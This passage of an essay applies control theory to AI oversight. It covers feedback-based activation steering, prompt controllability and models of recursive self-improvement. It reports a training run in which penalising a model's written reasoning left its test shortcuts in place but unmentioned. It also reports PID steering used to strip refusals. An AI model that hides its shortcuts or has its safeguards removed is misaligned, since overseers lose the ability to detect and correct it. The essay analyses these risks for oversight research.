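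*Out of Control* allows for the possibility that the controlled system has aims of its own. It suggests treating the interaction between AI systems as a game, in which each player chooses its best strategy given the other's, and then changing the rules or rewards so that cooperation becomes the best choice. But solving the game requires specifying what each player is trying to achieve, and overseers who suspect a system of hiding its goals lack that information. Perrier's position paper uses a toy system to illustrate the proposal rather than test it.

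Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that "stability" already has two meanings in this area. Control engineers use it to describe how a system moves over time. Some machine-learning researchers use it to mean that a model's predictions stay good when the data change, as when a car's camera is recalibrated. Only the second meaning applies to a program that labels each photograph separately, because the program has no motion over time.

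The paper therefore divides AI systems into static, non-stationary and dynamic ones, and sets out to define stability, robustness and sensitivity in terms general enough for all three, an approach it calls "data control". It leaves precise definitions for particular systems to later work, so it is better read as a proposed vocabulary than as a way to keep any given system safe. The distinction it draws is still useful, because a proof about one kind of stability is sometimes easy to mistake for a proof about the other.

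### Steering with three terms

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) built and tested a feedback controller for language models in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer the token has an activation, which is a long list of numbers. To make a model less toxic, researchers can run it on toxic and harmless examples, average the activations for each set at each layer, and subtract the toxic average from the harmless one. The difference at layer k, r(k), is called a steering vector. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activations moves them towards the harmless average.

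Nguyen and colleagues treat the layer number as time. The harmless average is the set point and r(k) is the error, so a correction of Kₚ times r(k) is proportional control. They show that three common methods, Activation Addition, Directional Ablation and Mean-AcT, can be written this way. If that is right, these methods should have the same weakness as Watt's governor, which always left an offset.

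In one dimension, their equation for the average error e is

e(k+1) = a[e(k) − u(k)] + w

Here u is the correction, a is how strongly a layer passes on a change, and w is a disturbance that comes mostly from differences between prompts. With u = Kₚe, the error settles at

e = w/[1 − a(1 − Kₚ)]

If a is 0.9 and w is 0.1, the error settles at 0.18 when Kₚ is 0.5 and at 0.10 when Kₚ is 1. It settles at zero only if w is zero. Nguyen and colleagues saw the error level off in the same way in a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and in a trained model, Qwen2.5-3B.

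Their remedy is Minorsky's three-term rule, with layers in place of seconds:

u(k) = Kₚr(k) + Kᵢ[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d[r(k) − r(k−1)]

The integral term keeps accumulating until it cancels the disturbance. In the example, with Kₚ at 0.5 and Kᵢ at 0.1, an initial error of 1 passes zero at the fourth layer, overshoots to −0.11 at the seventh and then returns to zero. The derivative term is meant to reduce this overshoot by weakening the correction while the error is falling quickly. It clearly did so in the two models that Nguyen and colleagues plotted. But weakening the correction early also leaves more error for the integral term to accumulate, so the derivative term does not always reduce the overshoot. In the example, setting K_d to 0.2 increases the overshoot slightly, to −0.12.

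The older methods are feedback only in a loose sense. Activation Addition takes its averages from an unsteered model, so the correction at one layer never affects the "error" at the next, which makes the method more like open-loop control than a governor. Mean-AcT is closer to feedback because its designers compute the vectors layer by layer and include the effect of earlier corrections. Nguyen and colleagues' toxicity tests also work layer by layer, but even there the feedback occurs only while the researchers are preparing the vectors. When a user types a question, the model gets the prepared vectors whatever its activations are.

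The toxicity tests used 1,000 prompts, and the results are averages over 10 runs. The table gives the percentage of replies that a classifier labeled toxic, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Steering | Gemma2-2B, toxic | Llama3-8B, toxic | Gemma2-2B, MMLU | Llama3-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 5.80 | 53.1 | 65.3 |
| Activation Addition | 3.96 | 5.57 | 53.0 | 65.5 |
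| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 0.68 | 1.21 | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| PID | 0.51 | 0.72 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

PID steering cut toxicity about eightfold in both Gemma and Llama and slightly reduced their general knowledge. Layer-by-layer proportional steering alone cut toxicity sixfold in one model and almost fivefold in the other. The reported spread is about 0.2 points for Gemma and 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama, so the extra reduction from the integral and derivative terms is less certain than the reduction from steering itself.

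In the second test, which had the opposite aim, Nguyen and colleagues steered seven models away from refusing and counted how often they complied with harmful requests. PID steering beat the standard difference-of-averages method on all seven, by between 0.3 and 5.8 percentage points. They tested on 104 requests, a fifth of the AdvBench set, so each request counts for about one percentage point and most of these gains amount to one or two requests. The difference was larger on a version of Gemma2-9B trained to keep refusing after a bad start, where the standard method succeeded 12 per cent of the time and PID steering 35 per cent. A better steering method helps anyone with access to a model's activations, including someone who wants to remove its safeguards.

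The stability guarantee is that if the disturbance is bounded, the error averaged over a set of prompts stays bounded across the layers, and the integral term can cancel a steady disturbance of a kind the steering can reach. Because the guarantee concerns the average, if the error is +5 on one prompt and −5 on another, the average is zero and the controller corrects neither. The analysis treats each layer as roughly linear and counts the curvature as part of the disturbance. It also describes where the error ends up in the long run, while a real model has only a few dozen layers. The most important limit is that the guarantee covers distances between activations, and only tests like those in the table can show whether a small distance means harmless text.

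Even within those limits, the guarantee is not yet secure. The proof for the integral term contains a sign error. With the sign corrected, the simpler system used to bound the error grows without limit, so it provides no bound. The stated condition is also too weak, because it allows negative integral gains, which mean positive feedback. For Gemma2-9B, it permits any integral gain between −0.23 and 0.23. In the one-dimensional equation with a and Kₚ at 1 and Kᵢ at −0.1, the condition holds but the error grows by about 9 per cent a layer. Positive gains are stable in the same case, as Nguyen and colleagues intended, and the measured results do not depend on the proof.

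*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a later method that does measure activations while the model is in use. It compares how strongly a feature is present at each layer with a target, and corrects in proportion to the gap. Suppose the target is 3 and the feature is at 1 for one user's prompt and at 3 for another's. A fixed push of 2 would bring the first to the target but move the second to 5, whereas this controller would leave the second almost unchanged. The method computes its gains in advance from a linear approximation of the layers, because recalculating them for every word would be too slow. The calculation also leaves out the fact that each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

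*Controllable AI* gives a reason to want corrections of this kind while a model runs, which is that developers cannot list every user, task and setting in advance, so training alone cannot guarantee behaviour that depends on them. Most training is also open-loop. The model learns to predict the next word of a text that somebody else wrote, and never has to continue from its own mistakes. Control engineers have long known that a description fitted to open-loop data can be badly wrong once the loop is closed.

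### How far a prompt can move a model

Most people can correct a language model only by typing to it. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked how much control this gives. They call an output reachable from a given opening if some sequence of prompts produces it. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if every output in the range is reachable from every opening.

They estimate both by sampling, which requires no knowledge of how the model works. Divide the outputs into N bins and ignore any bin that comes up with probability less than p. To find all the remaining bins with confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples has to be at least N and at least

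log(δ/N)/log(1 − p)

With 10 bins and both p and δ at 0.05, this comes to 104 samples for each opening.

In one experiment, a simulated user asked three small models for a story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. A program scored each story, and the user then told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. None of the models was fully controllable within five turns. When the first request included five worked examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level from at least 90 per cent of openings, but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

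The corrections also tended to overshoot because the models responded to feedback with too much gain. When a user told a model that its story was too formal, the model often made the next one much too informal, even though the message gave the exact size of the error.

Producing a value at some point is also much easier than producing it on request. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but even the one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Cheng and colleagues' results improved with model size, so their figures are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

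The sampling method also applies to larger models, but it is harder to use for safety, because a developer who wants to show that a model does not produce a certain harmful output has to account for rare events. With two bins, safe and unsafe, and p set to 1 in 10,000, the formula requires about 37,000 samples for each opening. Even then, the result would hold only for prompts drawn in the same way as the samples, and an attacker looks for prompts that ordinary users almost never write.

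### Correcting the reading

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers a sensor that no earlier machine had. A model that plans to take a shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the program, often writes that down. Overseers may be tempted to use this sensor for correction too, by penalising the model whenever it writes about a shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

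An overseer who counted only the open mentions would have reported a large improvement. In the two-part system, the mentions are x, the unmentioned shortcuts are z, and the penalty affected both, as in the third row of the table. This did not require the model to plan to deceive anyone, because training reduces whatever is penalized, and writing about a shortcut was penalized.

This was one accidental run on one model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Its direction is what one would expect whenever a reading is easier to change than the thing it measures. For example, warming a thermostat with a lamp raises its reading without warming the rest of the house.

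Google gave the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This policy keeps the reasoning useful as a sensor but limits what developers can do with it. They can read the reasoning, notice a shortcut and look for the fault in the task or reward that encouraged it. If they then keep retraining until the reasoning looks clean, they are again selecting for clean reasoning, only more slowly. To find out whether the shortcuts have gone, they need a second measurement that played no part in the correction, such as a check of what the model did to the program.

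## Self-improvement as positive feedback

Developers have to check every new model afresh, and AI systems now do part of the work of building the next one. If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI, they form a positive feedback loop. Such a loop is a fault in a governor, but AI companies want this one, and the dispute is about how fast it will run.

### The second cybernetics

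Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, complained that cybernetics had concentrated on feedback that counteracts deviations and neglected feedback that amplifies them. For example, water collects in a small crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, which then collects more water. A city can begin similarly. A farmer settles by chance at one spot on a uniform plain, others follow, one of them opens a tool shop, and a village grows around it, so there is no geographical reason for the city's location.

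Maruyama told the two kinds of loop apart by counting the opposing links, in which an increase in one thing reduces the next. A loop counteracts a change if it has an odd number of opposing links and amplifies it if the number is even. For example, more people produce more garbage, which breeds more bacteria, which cause more disease, which reduces the population. This loop has one opposing link, so it counteracts the change. But more people also bring modernisation and better sanitation, which reduces bacteria and therefore disease, so the population grows further. That loop has two opposing links, so it amplifies the change. The same rule applied to the ring of magnets in Ashby's homeostat, which became unstable when the operator reversed a second connection.

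The rule gives the direction of the feedback but not its strength. Maruyama noted that an amplifying loop can become self-limiting. For example, profits pay for investment, which brings more profit, until taxes take enough to keep the amount of capital steady.

He also imagined a "deviation-amplifying inventing machine", which would take an initial idea and keep developing it in the same direction. Such a machine would be efficient but hard to redirect once started, so he suggested adding some randomness and counteracting feedback. He did not suggest that the machine would redesign itself.

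### Good's last invention

The mathematician I. J. Good did suggest this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He had written a first draft by April 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Maruyama dated his article June 1963, so Good is unlikely to have taken the idea from it.

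Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation on Bookmate includes this condition, but the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits it. Good also believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

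Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as he said, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something that AI cannot supply.

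### A model of research that speeds itself up

Maruyama, in *This Week’s Citation Classic*, later complained that many economists were "still trapped" in theories of equilibrium. Economists who study AI research now use models of amplification. In a simple version, let R be all the research done so far and A the capability of AI, with

A = Rʳ

The exponent r is the return to research. Doubling R multiplies A by 2ʳ, so r is lower if ideas get harder to find. Now let AI do all the research, at a rate proportional to its capability. In suitable units,

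dR/dt = A = Rʳ

Under this equation, each doubling of R takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 4,096-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20 years | 256-fold |

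At r = 1.2, the doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. No real process could do this, and r would have to fall below 1 as research approached physical limits.

The value r = 1 separates accelerating from slowing growth. A disturbance grows on both sides of this line, so it differs from Maxwell's boundary between stable machines, in which a disturbance dies away, and unstable ones. Even at r = 0.8, capability has no ceiling, though it takes longer to reach any given level.

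If two companies follow the same equation and one starts a month ahead, it stays a month ahead. The absolute gap between them still widens for any positive r, because each month produces more research than the last. The percentage lead grows if r is above 1 and shrinks if r is below 1. After R has doubled ten times, a 1 per cent lead in R becomes about 4 per cent at r = 1.2 and about a quarter of 1 per cent at r = 0.8. This matters to people who fear that a company or a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

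### How large is r?

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether better software could cause an intelligence explosion without more hardware. The answer depends largely on r, which measures how much software improves as research effort grows. Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried to estimate r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by comparing growth in the number of published papers, their proxy for research effort, with improvements in AI software.

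*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals include values below 1, and one of them runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses an idea that came largely from computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the work behind it. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power. Some of the progress credited to research may have come from larger computers, which would make r look too high.

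Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate, from figures for OpenAI. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models tripled. Taking natural logarithms of these growth rates, and giving compute two-thirds of the weight, the return is

r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is close enough to 1 that small errors in the inputs could put it on either side. A larger problem is that the loop increases the number of AI researchers but not the amount of compute. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research effort and stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises that effort by only 26 per cent. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides every estimate of r by three, which turns a range of 1.2 to 1.9 into about 0.4 to 0.6.

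How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two models. In one, researchers could largely make up for a shortage of compute. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, they could hardly do so, and extra AI researchers would mostly wait for the same machines. Chan and colleagues reply that small experiments already predict some results of large ones, and that better predictions could save compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their discoveries.

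Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if nothing else slowed it. Using averages of the paper-based estimates, they find that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and software would then improve as much in five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace.

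That calculation assumes doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by about 2.6. This is generous because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the rate, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up in about 23 months. Progress would still accelerate, but developers would have six more months to notice.

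### Is the loop already strong enough?

These estimates are for a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated loop could already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Making AI algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. On their rough estimate of the return to research, the loop can sustain its acceleration only if those 6.5 points make research about 2.7 times as productive, or about 15 per cent for each point.

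Recent progress seems to fall short of this. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, and the company's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a compounded productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, and the engineers probably overestimated the benefit.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first seven points had brought no benefit and the last nine had brought all of it, the figure for those nine would be just over 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

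METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

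If r were above 1 and AI did the research, doubling times should keep getting shorter. They shortened once, around 2024, from roughly seven months to three, but companies were also adding staff and compute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 2.9 months. The previous version of the tests gave 109 days, or 3.6 months, for the same period. Since changing the tests can move the figure by 20 days, the difference between 2.9 and 3.6 months is not evidence of a slowdown, and the series is too rough to show a gradual acceleration.

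A time horizon is also a poor measure of how useful the work is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an algorithm.

Anthropic measured its own research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 per cent in March. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

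Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest to automate.

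The same arithmetic limits improvements to software. If two processes each use half the compute and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

### Short and long forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

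The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil said there was about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only the narrow abilities used in AI research, which may improve much faster than abilities that depend on scarce data or slow experiments. AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 and still take until 2040 to automate everything else. But the forecasts do conflict about superhuman AI in the next two years, since Erdil gives it a lower probability even over a period one year longer.

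A speed-up at one company is good evidence that AI can help with research, but weaker evidence for the short forecasts, because research can speed up at first and then slow down if r is below 1.

### A wait between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

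The wait resembles damping, but damping cannot stabilise this kind of loop. Drag calmed Jenkin's governor because other forces were already pulling it back towards its proper speed. A pendulum balanced upside down has no such force, and near the top its angle x obeys

d²x/dt² + b dx/dt − x = 0

Without drag, a small tilt of the pendulum grows at a rate of 1. The rate falls to 0.41 when the drag coefficient b is 2, and to 0.10 when b is 10. No amount of drag brings the rate to zero, so a thick liquid only gives someone more time to catch the pendulum.

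A wait can still change how the growth unfolds. Suppose that r is 1.2, the first doubling of research takes 180 days, and the company waits 75 days after each doubling. Including the wait, the first doubling takes 255 days instead of 180, and the tenth takes 127 instead of 52. The wait takes up a larger share of each round as research gets faster. Because no doubling can take less than 75 days, growth approaches a steady exponential instead of reaching infinity in a finite time.

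This works only if the rule ties the wait to the amount of progress. If the rule instead required one wait for each "much stronger" model, a company that fit four doublings into one model would wait once instead of four times, and one that released many small upgrades might never have to wait.

The wait also allows correction only if the test results can change what happens next. A company that resumes after 75 days whatever the tests find is using open-loop control, like a toaster. Amodei's other proposals could close the loop, because an outside tester might find a fault and a government could then block the next training run. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest making further development conditional on adequate safety measures.

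The right length for the wait is uncertain. Chan and colleagues report that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, so a test that takes 60 days for one model might take much longer for the next, but a fixed wait allows the same time for both. Testers could use some of the wait to measure how much the new model speeds up research, which would improve the estimates of r and show how soon the next model might arrive.

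If the tests reveal nothing, or nobody acts on them, the wait mainly postpones the same risks. The company's staff and older models can keep working in the meantime, so the next step may even be larger. Waiting can still help where safeguards depend on physical work that takes time. However quickly an AI system designs a vaccine, people still have to manufacture and distribute it, while the virus spreads by itself.

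Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term means that regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large companies can usually afford audits and delays more easily than new competitors. Chan and colleagues, who favour developing ways to pace AI research, accept that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. Delay also harms anyone waiting for a medical treatment that faster research would have found. In the example, ten waits add up to just over two years.

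Another difficulty is that competitors who do not wait could catch up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. A single 90-day wait could use up most of that lead.

Enforcing the rule would be hard even within one country, because companies use new models internally before they release them. A company could break the rule without publishing anything, so outsiders would need access to records of which models its researchers were using and for what.
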